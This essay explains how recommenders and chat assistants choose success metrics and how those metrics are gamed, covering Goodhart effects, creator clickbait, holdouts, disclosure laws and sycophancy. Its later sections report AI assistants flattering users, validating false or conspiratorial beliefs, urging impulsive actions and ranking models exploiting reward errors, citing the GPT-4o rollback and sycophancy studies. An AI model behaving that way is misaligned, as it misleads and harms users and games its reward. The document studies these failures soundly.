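Much of the feedback arrives late or never. A member may take weeks to finish a series and never rate it. If Netflix waited for complete information, its recommender would be out of date and especially bad at recommending new titles. Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback. For example, completing a series might earn 1 point and a thumbs-up 0.5. After the first evening, a model might predict a 40% chance that a member will finish the series and a 10% chance of a thumbs-up, for an expected reward of 0.45. If the member has watched most of the series a week later, those chances might be 80% and 15%,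 and the expected reward would rise to 0.875.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions still come from observed behaviour, but argue that a simple formula based on thumbs-up is easier to reason about than a complicated function of viewing patterns. This is a fair point about clarity, but the predictions may still favour whatever short-term behaviour usually comes before a thumbs-up.

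Netflix has also found that improved models often do better in tests on past data but then have no effect, or a negative one, on measures of long-term satisfaction in live experiments. Pan and colleagues say this usually happens because the proxy reward isn't fully aligned with long-term satisfaction, so a better model optimizes more effectively for the wrong target. They then adjust the reward and test again. They give no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how well the method works.

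### Putting return into the reward

Other researchers have tried to optimise directly for users returning. Zhang and colleagues describe AURO, a method that researchers at Kuaishou helped develop. It turns the time until a user's next session into a reward at the end of the current session, then passes that reward back to the earlier ranking decisions.

Dividing the credit fairly is hard. In a session of 20 items with *γ* = 0.9, a final reward of 1 counts as 1 for the last item but only 0.14 for the first. Yet the first item may be the reason the user came back. The system can learn this only by comparing a very large number of sessions with different items.

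Later methods were designed to assign credit more precisely. One, Future Impact Decomposition, divides the future value among items according to either learned weights or users' immediate feedback. With immediate feedback, the most clickable items may again get most of the credit. Another, IURO, learns how much each item contributed to a user's return, but it can't use the same information when ranking new items. Zhang and colleagues' main objection is that such methods mostly learn what predicts return, which may not be what causes it.

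Not every system that uses reinforcement learning has a long-term goal. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec, Kuaishou's newer recommender, learns to agree with an existing ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward, so its goals are only as good as that model's. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, reviewed 228 industrial papers with live experiments and noted that academic work on combining several objectives is often tested only in simulation, so its results need to be read with care.

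### When instructions and behaviour conflict

Users can also tell a service what they want. In October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that accept requests in plain language. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), users can add and manage topics, describe what they want to see more or less of, and answer follow-up questions after clicking "Interested" or "Not interested". Language models interpret the requests, and recommendations change within the same session. Meta combines what users write with what it has already learned from their behaviour.

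User wellbeing and click-through may conflict. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness.

Suppose that item B is about this illness and the user asks to see less of it. The operator could treat the request as one more term and subtract 0.03 from B's score. With *s* = 2 and *r* = 20, B drops from 0.164 to 0.134, just behind A. The user then reads a couple of related articles, and B's predicted click rate rises from 7% to 10%. If 70% of clickers are still satisfied, B's score becomes:

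0.10 + 2 × 0.07 − 20 × 0.0002 − 0.03 = 0.206

B is back in first place, although the user never withdrew the request. If the operator had removed B before scoring, reading could not have brought it back.

Trattner argues that reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. A pause or exclusion should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while "show less" can adapt to later behaviour. Meta already offers both kinds of control. Its *User Control* describes "Not interested" as feedback that Meta's systems consider, and lists an option to hide posts containing chosen words.

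An operator could handle "show less" requests with a limit instead of a fixed penalty. If the user wants a topic to take up no more than 5% of the feed, the system can increase the penalty on that topic whenever it exceeds that share. The request then continues to affect the feed even when the user's behaviour suggests they want more of the topic.

Requests to see more of something can reasonably fade. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Meta gives newly added interests extra weight for a limited period. The user can try the topic during that time, and the system can learn from the response. Someone who asks for opera but always skips it may have been expressing an aspiration rather than a current taste, but the service could check with them before dropping the topic. When a user excludes a topic, the system gets no such evidence, because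 the user no longer sees those items.

User instructions can also fail, because people change their minds and a system may misunderstand a request or put an item under the wrong topic. Trattner therefore wants services to show how they interpreted a request and let users correct it. He also thinks pausing recommendations on a subject shouldn't hide accounts the user follows or block searches.

European Union law requires platforms to explain the main ways their recommenders work and how users can influence them. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending that users' feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects.

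An operator can check its logs to see whether an excluded topic returns too early, and whether users who choose "show less" then see less of that topic than similar users who made no request. These checks would show whether the controls work as promised, but not whether they improve wellbeing. Few people use such controls, so the operator's own weights will still determine what most users see.

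## Keeping the metrics from being gamed

Once an operator gives satisfaction ratings, return visits or user reports a weight in its ranking formula, people have a reason to change those numbers. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure people optimise tends to stop tracking the thing they care about. Deliberate gaming causes some of this, but a metric can also stop tracking welfare when everyone involved is honest.

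### How optimising spoils a measure

The result of a launch test is a change's true effect plus random noise. A team that launches the changes with the best results will therefore pick many that were merely lucky. Suppose that the true effects average zero, that the noise is independent of them and has four times their variance, and that both follow a normal distribution. For a change that measures +3:

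average true gain = measured gain × (variance of true effects ÷ total variance) = 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6

Ten such launches would add up to +30 in the team's reports, but only about +6 in a comparison with a holdout. The team was still right to launch them, since +0.6 is an improvement, but it overstated the gain. With four times as many users in each test, the noise would have the same variance as the true effects, and a measured result of +3 would correspond to a true effect of +1.5 on average. Feed ranking has the same problem, because the top items tend to be ones whose appeal the model has overestimated.

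A measure can also fail when an operator pushes it beyond its tested range. Suppose people who see five topics are happier than people who see two, so the operator rewards variety, measured by entropy. An even split across five topics has an entropy of 1.61, while an even split across fifty has 3.91. A recommender that maximises entropy will keep adding topics, including ones that bore the user, although the evidence covers only feeds with two to five. This can harm users, and more data from feeds with two to five topics won't reveal it.

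People also change their behavior in response to a metric. Ratings are a useful sign of quality if viewers give high ratings to good videos, but once creators learn to plead for five stars, a high rating may show only that the creator asked for it.

### What a model can exploit

Training steers a ranking model towards whatever earns the reward. Kuaishou's satisfaction question appears after seven seconds or at the halfway point, so a model trained on the answers could favour videos that start well and end badly. A model rewarded for next-day return could favour stories that break off before the ending. Both examples are hypothetical. The closest documented pattern comes from Netflix, where models that did better in tests on past data often failed to improve long-term satisfaction.

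A model can lower the report rate by showing unpleasant posts to people who rarely file reports. Suppose a post would upset two viewers equally, but one has a 0.05% predicted chance of reporting it and the other, who rarely reports anything, has a 0.005% chance. With X's weight of −234, the post loses 0.117 points in the first viewer's feed but only 0.012 in the second's. Reports fall as such posts move to viewers like the second, even if just as many people are upset. An operator could avoid this by estimating how objectionable the post is to viewers in general, instead of how likely this viewer is to report it.

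### What a product team can adjust

A product team can improve its metrics without improving the feed. Suppose that half of all visits end with a finished video, and that users are satisfied with 75% of these visits and 45% of the rest. A survey of all visits would give 60% satisfaction. If the team moves the question to the end of a video, only people who finish one see it, and measured satisfaction rises to 75% even though users are no happier. Similarly, more notifications can raise the return rate, and a longer reporting form can lower the report rate.

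There is better evidence that companies choose survey wording to suit a purpose. Facebook reportedly did so with its "good for the world" question, which it described as "meant to support demotion models" in a 2020 internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Default settings can also produce misleading evidence about what users want. According to an internal Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. A company could use the first figure to claim that almost nobody wants the feature.

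*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, warns of a similar problem with chronological feeds. If a law requires a platform to offer one and the feed works badly, users will switch back, and the platform can claim that they prefer ranking by engagement.

The same report describes the incentive behind much of this. Technology companies commonly give each team a few numerical targets for a quarter or a year and may tie pay and recognition to them, so staff have little reason to look for flaws in the metrics they are trying to raise.

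### How creators respond

Creators have copied content that scores well. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups aimed at African American, Christian and Native American users. These operators mainly reposted content that had already attracted high engagement, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

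Creators could also ask viewers to choose "satisfied" whenever a survey appears. But Kuaishou shows its question on only about 0.5% of views, so most of these requests would have no effect. Groups of users who organise false reports have the same problem, since they can't choose to receive a random survey.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a recommendation. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into gaming tricks such as clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement. In one version of the model:

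- engagement = quality + gaming
- value to the user = quality − gaming ÷ *t* + α
- cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of an item made with no effort. The effort of gaming, γ, is below 1, so tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. The user rejects any item with negative value, so the platform recommends the most engaging of the rest.

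With *t* = 1 and α = 1, a creator who invests nothing in quality can use one unit of gaming before the user rejects the item, while one who invests 0.5 can use 1.5 units. Content with more tricks therefore also tends to be better, which would explain why a well-made video may have a lurid thumbnail.

Suppose that two creators compete for a user whose attention is worth 1 to each of them. At equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the model gives these averages for the item the user sees:

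| Ranking method | Cost of gaming (γ) | Quality | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random order | either | 0 | 1 |
| Quality alone | either | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when gaming takes creators no effort, ranking by engagement is always worse for users than random order if all users have the same tolerance for tricks and α, the value of content with neither tricks nor quality, is positive. Ranking by engagement leads creators to add tricks until the user is barely willing to stay, which cancels all the value of their work. Under random order, creators have no reason to add tricks or quality. When users differ in their tolerance, either method can be better for them.

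When gaming is harder, quality falls because creators spend more of their effort on tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform might improve quality by publishing its metric, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game it. But in the table, easier gaming raises quality while reducing the user's value from 0.08 to zero. The model also assumes that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it, which clickbait prevents. The model is therefore a weak argument for publishing the formula, though there may be others.

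Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between gaming and quality in survey data about tweets. They measured gaming by the tweet author's anger and quality by the number of likes. In engagement-ranked feeds the correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13. Likes are a form of engagement, so people may have liked some tweets for their anger.

The model is more useful as a guide to choosing a metric. Creators use tricks because tricks raise the score with less effort than quality does. If a unit of gaming took half as much effort as a unit of quality but added only 0.4 to the score, while quality added 1, creators would do better to work on quality. A survey-based score can therefore discourage clickbait even if clickbait still fools some respondents. Immorlica and colleagues show that when users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by quality can produce more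 engagement than ranking by engagement. They suggest that platforms could approximate quality with occasional feedback from users.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct check on a satisfaction model is a random survey whose answers are never used to train it. If the ranking has learned to exploit the model's errors, predicted satisfaction will rise while satisfaction in the survey stays flat. The operator gives up some scarce training data, and detecting a fall from 60% to 59% satisfied takes about 38,000 answers in each period, or 1.9 million invitations at a 2% response rate. The check also becomes less reliable if teams keep launching whichever changes score best on the survey, because they are partly selecting for its noise.

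Rotating the survey questions makes it harder to tune a product to one wording. But if the total number of answers stays the same and is split evenly among four questions, each question's margin of error doubles. New questions also break long-term trends, so keeping one question constant is sensible. Rotation doesn't help with errors that affect all the questions, such as respondents' failure to notice false information.

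Some metrics work better in pairs, because gaming one tends to create a visible discrepancy with the other. Hiding the report button lowers the report rate but doesn't change how many people say in a survey that they had a bad experience. Sending more notifications increases total return visits but not unprompted ones. The second metric requires more surveys or experiments, and both metrics in a pair can still mislead. If upset users leave, both reports and surveyed bad experiences will fall, while a strong habit increases both kinds of return visits.

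An operator can also cap how much a proxy can change an item's score, which limits the damage from a prediction error without correcting it. With the score pClick + 2 × pSatisfied, item B from the earlier examples gets 0.168 and item A gets 0.160. Suppose that item D has a 6% chance of a click, and that its creator has tricked the model into predicting that everyone who clicks will be satisfied. D then scores 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18 and ranks first. If the satisfaction term can't exceed 0.10, D drops to 0.16 and B ranks first again. But a cap of 0.06 would put A ahead of B, because it would also lower the score of B, which really does satisfy people.

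To correct the error, the operator has to survey users indefinitely and retrain the model on their new answers, including answers about the new kinds of content that creators have made in response to the model. The correction is delayed, so with monthly retraining a new trick may work for weeks. If the survey always appears when users are happy, retraining on new answers will reproduce the error.

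Long holdouts, which keep some users on the old design, catch losses that short tests miss. Moehring and colleagues recommend starting a new holdout every year and running each one for at least 12 months. Holdout users would still get changes that prevent direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. Holdouts also require the company to maintain an old system alongside the new one, and some users miss out on improvements.

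A company can also make its changes look good by neglecting the holdout. Suppose a year of changes lowers satisfaction from 60% to 59%, while satisfaction in the holdout falls to 57% because nobody retrains its models. The comparison then shows a gain of two points. Even a well-maintained holdout can fail to reveal harm from creators gaming the metric, because its users see many of the same gamed posts as everyone else.

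Such tricks are harder when the ranking team doesn't control the measurements. If another team owns the surveys, the reporting form and the holdouts, the ranking team can't on its own move a question to a moment when users are likely to answer more favourably. This separation requires more staff and slows product work. Both teams also still answer to the same executives, who may prefer good news.

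An outside auditor can be more independent, but needs access to private data and enough expertise to understand the ranking system. The company usually pays the auditor, who then has a reason to stay on good terms with it. An auditor who only confirms the company's calculations can also approve a poor metric.

### Symptoms and checks

None of these symptoms proves that anyone has gamed a metric, but each one justifies a specific check.

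| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted satisfaction rises, but fresh survey answers stay flat | The ranking favours items the model overrates | Survey a random sample of the highest-scoring items, then retrain |
| Survey satisfaction jumps overnight | A change in wording, timing or who gets the survey | Ask a random group in the old way |
| Satisfaction rises while return falls | Dissatisfied users have left | Email a survey to people who stopped visiting |
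| Total return rises, but unprompted return falls | More notifications | Turn notifications off for a random group |
| Reports fall, but surveyed bad experiences don't | Reporting has become harder, or people have given up on it | Compare how many people start and finish the form |
| Reports on one post surge, with few extra views | A coordinated campaign | Look for links between the accounts and review the post |
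| A creator's ratings rise, but random survey answers don't | Requests for ratings | Compare videos with and without such requests |
| Launch gains add up to more than the holdout shows | Lucky results or effects that fade | Repeat the best tests on new users |
| The holdout group's scores steadily worsen | Outdated models | Check when the company last retrained them |

### What an outside reviewer should ask for

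Outsiders usually can't run these checks, so they need the company to disclose how it measures success. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms publish:

- the data and weights that each recommender uses
- the metrics for long-term value to users, including how the company calculates them, over what period and for which groups, such as the heaviest 1% of users
- the metrics by which the company judges the teams that design its recommenders
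- holdout results, including how many users are still active after 1, 6 and 12 months, what they say about their experiences, and measures of wellbeing or harm

The team metrics may be the most revealing item. Moehring and colleagues see cause for alarm if these metrics consistently cover only engagement. They also warn that a company could publish one set of metrics and judge its staff by another, so they want independent auditors to be able to check the team metrics too. For holdouts, the auditor should compare both versions of the recommender and check that the holdout's members resemble other users.

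Moehring and colleagues suggest grouping the weights into quartiles, because raw numbers are hard to interpret and companies may claim them as trade secrets. A reviewer should also ask how much each term typically contributes, because even a very large weight may add little to most scores if the action is rare, as with reports on X. It is also worth requesting the survey questions, their timing, their response rates and a dated list of changes to them, because a rise in satisfaction means little without this information.

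Existing law covers only part of this. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommenders and requires independent audits of platforms with over 45 million EU users, according to Moehring and colleagues. In March 2025, they found that the platforms' explanations listed many signals, but only TikTok and Snap gave any information about how those signals were weighted. No platform disclosed which metrics it used to judge either its recommenders or the teams behind them.

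The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires more detail. Platforms must explain how they assess content quality and users' stated preferences, and how they weight these assessments against other signals. They must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effects on how much people view or engage with content that they consider low quality, that goes against their stated preferences or that breaks the platform's rules.

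The same section requires figures on how many notifications users get, from the 10th percentile to the 99.9th, with hourly figures between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. A reviewer could use these to see whether a rising return rate coincided with more late-night notifications. But the 2025 text doesn't require a long holdout, a measure of wellbeing or an independent audit.

These requirements come from the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), whose opening section took effect on 1 July 2025. The Legislature's later *Chapter 111* amends them, so a reviewer needs to check which wording applies to the period in question. A separate Minnesota law on warning labels was on hold in July 2026 because of a legal challenge, according to Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026).

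The Minnesota Legislature's bill *SF 4380*, introduced in March 2026, follows *Better Feeds* much more closely. It would require platforms to publish their weights by quartile and their team metrics, run 12-month holdouts and pay for a yearly independent audit. By default, recommenders that use personal data would have to maximise at least one metric of long-term value to users.

That last requirement would be open to gaming. The bill lets each platform choose the metric and allows it to use predicted survey answers, so a company could comply by maximising the output of its own satisfaction model. The auditor could confirm every published number without checking whether the model's predictions still match what users think.

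Surveys that the platform doesn't control are a useful check on gaming. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their online experiences, and Moehring and colleagues recommend using outside surveys of regret to test companies' claims. They cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z respondents reportedly wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never existed, while far fewer felt that way about YouTube or Netflix. A platform can't improve the result of such a poll by moving a question or retraining a model, though the poll also doesn't show which ranking change caused the regret.

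## Choosing metrics for a chat assistant

Session satisfaction helps to correct for clickbait in a feed, but it is the easiest metric to exploit in a chat assistant. A feed can only rank existing posts, so when creators learn that tricks raise the score, they need time to produce such posts, and the operator can watch them spread. A chat assistant writes its own output, so training pushes it directly towards whatever wording earns a high rating. It can also fit that wording to one person, for example by taking their side in a quarrel. The best-known result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

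### How ratings become a reward

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning step for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the system scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

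Users can't rate every response that the model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict people's judgements. In the usual version, it gives each response a score *r* such that:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)

If 60% of people prefer a flattering reply to a frank one, the flattering reply scores about 0.41 higher. Training favours the higher score in every such conversation, so unless another signal counteracts this, the assistant will end up flattering nearly everyone, including the 40% who preferred frankness.

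The weight on users' ratings decides whether the other signals can hold it back. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.80 on accuracy and the developer's own rules and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.65 and has a 75% chance:

reward = other signals + *k* × P(thumbs-up)

The frank reply scores higher when *k* = 0.5 (1.10 to about 1.03), but the flattering one scores higher when *k* = 1.5 (about 1.78 to 1.70). The ranking switches at *k* = 1, so a modest change in weight can reverse what the model learns.

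### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

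In OpenAI's checks before the launch, the model did well on standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test (a randomised comparison with the existing version) seemed to like it. But some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval. It trusted the users and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

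Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that users in the A/B test preferred the winning candidate's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their New York Times investigation, doesn't give the size of the increase or the length of the test, and OpenAI's own account of its A/B tests mentions only "usage patterns".

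The two accounts also differ on how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion was outside the formal tests, but the employees' account makes the launch look less like an oversight.

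Pairing ratings with daily return would not have exposed the problem, because flattery raised both.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of those updates. If the A/B test compared the April update with that version, it could have detected only the flattery that the April update added.

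OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Under the new launch rules in its fuller account of 2 May, problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (confident invention) can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish known limitations with each update. It did not disclose how much weight it gives users' ratings, before or after the changes, or how it measures long-term satisfaction, so outsiders can't tell how much the reward changed.

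### What developers say they optimise for

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But the company also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees returning as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

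The first of these aims is a good one for an assistant, although OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures progress toward it. OpenAI's reason for tracking whether users return is harder to accept, because daily return rates had risen for the sycophantic model only months earlier. Return rates can also fall when the assistant works well, since a complete answer gives users less reason to ask again.

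Commercial pressure favors the second measure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A goal like this can influence which candidate model a team launches, even though it doesn't make whether users return part of the reward for each reply.

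Daily return rates do not show why users come back. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, even though 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Many protested that the newer GPT-5.2 was cold by comparison. A daily-return metric would give this group the highest possible satisfaction score, but some may have been attached to the model's flattery, while others may have found that it suited their work better.

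In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) recommend training assistants on long-term outcomes for users instead of momentary satisfaction. They also suggest that assistants could check in with people periodically. These are research proposals and don't describe how Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude.

### High ratings for harmful conversations

The proposal rests on a study of real conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. A language model graded this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In severe cases, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy, or wrote complete romantic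 messages for a user to send, with instructions on when to send them.

Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 that people had rated with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025:

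| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had taken on a value judgement or action that wasn't their own | Well below average |

The last two rows differ because users noticed one problem more often than the other. People who had sent a message the assistant wrote for them often came back regretting it, with complaints such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied.

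These are correlations among people who chose to give a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* with three randomised experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. They first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. When users of a Reddit forum had agreed that somebody was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

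In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which forum users had judged them to be at fault. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards participants answered on seven-point scales:

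| Answer after the live chat | Effect of the agreeing version (points) |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +0.61 |

A developer that chose between the two versions by quality ratings or by whether users intended to return would pick the supportive one, which left people surer of themselves and less willing to make up with the other person in the dispute. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

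Asking users whether the advice was fair would not have helped. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants mentioned the assistant's objectivity about equally often whichever version they had talked to.

The live chat is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears because the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and nobody established who was at fault. Some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments with imagined disputes avoid this problem because there was a consensus about who was at fault, and they found larger effects on willingness to make amends (−1.34 and −1.04 points). None of the experiments had a neutral version, since people often took neutral replies as agreement. They therefore compare only support with disapproval, and a tactful reply that raised the other side's view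 might also have earned good ratings.

Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people intended to return, while OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users actually returned but apparently not their welfare. The two findings are consistent, but none of the published experiments discussed here measured both actual return and welfare over several months.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month, to test whether a more humanlike voice affected their emotional wellbeing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may chat more, but a developer still can't assume that its most frequent users are the ones it helps most. Sharma and colleagues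 also cite two randomised trials of sustained use. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing, although people in one trial readily followed the AI's personal advice.

### Asking after the advice has been tested

The regretful messages to Claude suggest a better time to ask for a rating. Suppose a developer tests an agreeable version of its assistant against a frank one, and asks about the same conversations twice:

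| Question | Agreeable | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up at the end of the conversation | 80% | 70% |
| "Did the advice help?", two weeks later | 45% | 60% |

The first row favours the agreeable version and the second favours the frank one. Detecting a 15-point gap takes about 175 answers per group, or about 8,700 invitations per group at a 2% response rate. The developer should draw the sample at random when the conversations take place and send the question by email. The question should include an option for people who haven't yet acted on the advice.

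Delayed answers come too late and are too few to train a model directly. A developer could train a preference model to predict them, much as Netflix predicts whether a member will finish a series, and keep collecting real answers to check the predictions.

Delaying the rating doesn't help if nothing tests the advice in the meantime. A user the assistant has convinced of a conspiracy theory will probably rate the conversation just as highly a month later. Someone other than the user has to check factual claims.

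### Asking whether the task was done

A question about the task, such as "Did you get done what you came to do?", is less easily skewed by flattery than one about satisfaction, because the user has a definite goal to judge against. Sometimes the developer can check without asking, for example by running tests on code. Software development makes up about 40% of Claude's conversations in the Anthropic sample.

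But a completed task isn't always a good outcome. The people who sent romantic messages written by Claude got exactly what they had asked for, often replied "perfect", and would have counted as successes until the regret set in. The right measure therefore depends on the use:

| Use | What to measure | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Whether the code passes tests and stays in use | Hours to weeks | Faults that the tests don't cover |
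| Factual questions | Whether independent checkers agree with the answer | At any time | Whether the user understood it |
| Personal advice | Whether users acted on it and are glad they did | Weeks | Advice that nothing ever tests |
| Emotional support | Mood, sleep and contact with other people, in a randomised comparison | Months | Harm to a small group |

The design of the question matters here, as in any survey. OpenAI's illustration of its reminder to take a break during long sessions shows a pop-up with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button fits someone who wants to stop because the conversation was useless. A developer that counted presses of "This was helpful" as completed tasks would overstate its success.

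### Telling dependence from usefulness

Some daily users bring a new task each time, and others return with the same worry. To tell them apart, a developer can classify a sample of conversations by purpose and ask users how they manage when the assistant is unavailable. A starting point is Sharma and colleagues' grading scale, which counts habitual checking as mild reliance, distress when the assistant is unavailable as moderate, and being unable to get through the day without it as severe.

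Reliance isn't harmful in itself. People who use satellite navigation lose the ability to steer by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues don't count this as disempowering, because it doesn't distort anyone's beliefs or values. A blind user may depend heavily on an assistant to read letters aloud and be much better off as a result. Reliance is more worrying when people return often, say they feel worse for it and drop other sources of help.

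A developer can also test what brings people back. Employees found the April 2025 candidate too eager to keep the conversation going, and ending each reply with a question or an offer can prompt people to return, somewhat as a notification does. The developer could remove those endings for a random group of users. If that group returned less often but completed the same share of tasks, the endings had been producing visits that people didn't need.

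The overall return rate can't reveal changes in a small group of users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or about 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. If all of them went from visiting every other day to visiting daily, the daily return rate would rise by only 0.075 percentage points.

### Checking a model's estimate of satisfaction

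Few users rate their conversations, but a language model can process all of them and estimate how satisfied each user was. These estimates are based on transcripts, which include the user's thanks and the assistant's confident statements but usually not what happened afterward. The model may also have the same biases that led the assistant to flatter users.

Anthropic's researchers tested a standard preference model on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to pick the best from increasingly large sets. Choosing from larger sets did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, although the developers had trained the model to favor honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. The grader that judged the replies was noisy and sometimes rated apparently equivalent replies differently.

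How a developer reports an automated grader's agreement with people also matters. In Sharma and colleagues' main study, over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. That is a weak standard on a four-level scale, because a model that graded every conversation "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people hadn't graded "severe". Cheng and colleagues found that their automated judge could reliably tell explicit endorsement from explicit disapproval, but not implicit endorsement from neutrality, so they left the last two out of their main results.

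As with feeds, accuracy can vary between topics. Suppose a satisfaction model agrees with users' delayed answers in 95% of coding conversations, 60% of conversations about relationships and 90% of the rest. If coding makes up 40% of conversations and relationships 5%, the model's overall agreement is 90.5%, even though it does little better than a coin toss on relationships. Before relying on the estimates, a developer should compare them with users' delayed answers for each kind of use, and separately for replies that agree with the user and replies that don't.

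### Why few reports mean little

Vulnerable users may be the least likely to complain. Someone who believes the assistant has uncovered a plot against them sees it as an ally, and someone in crisis may not have the energy to fill out a form.

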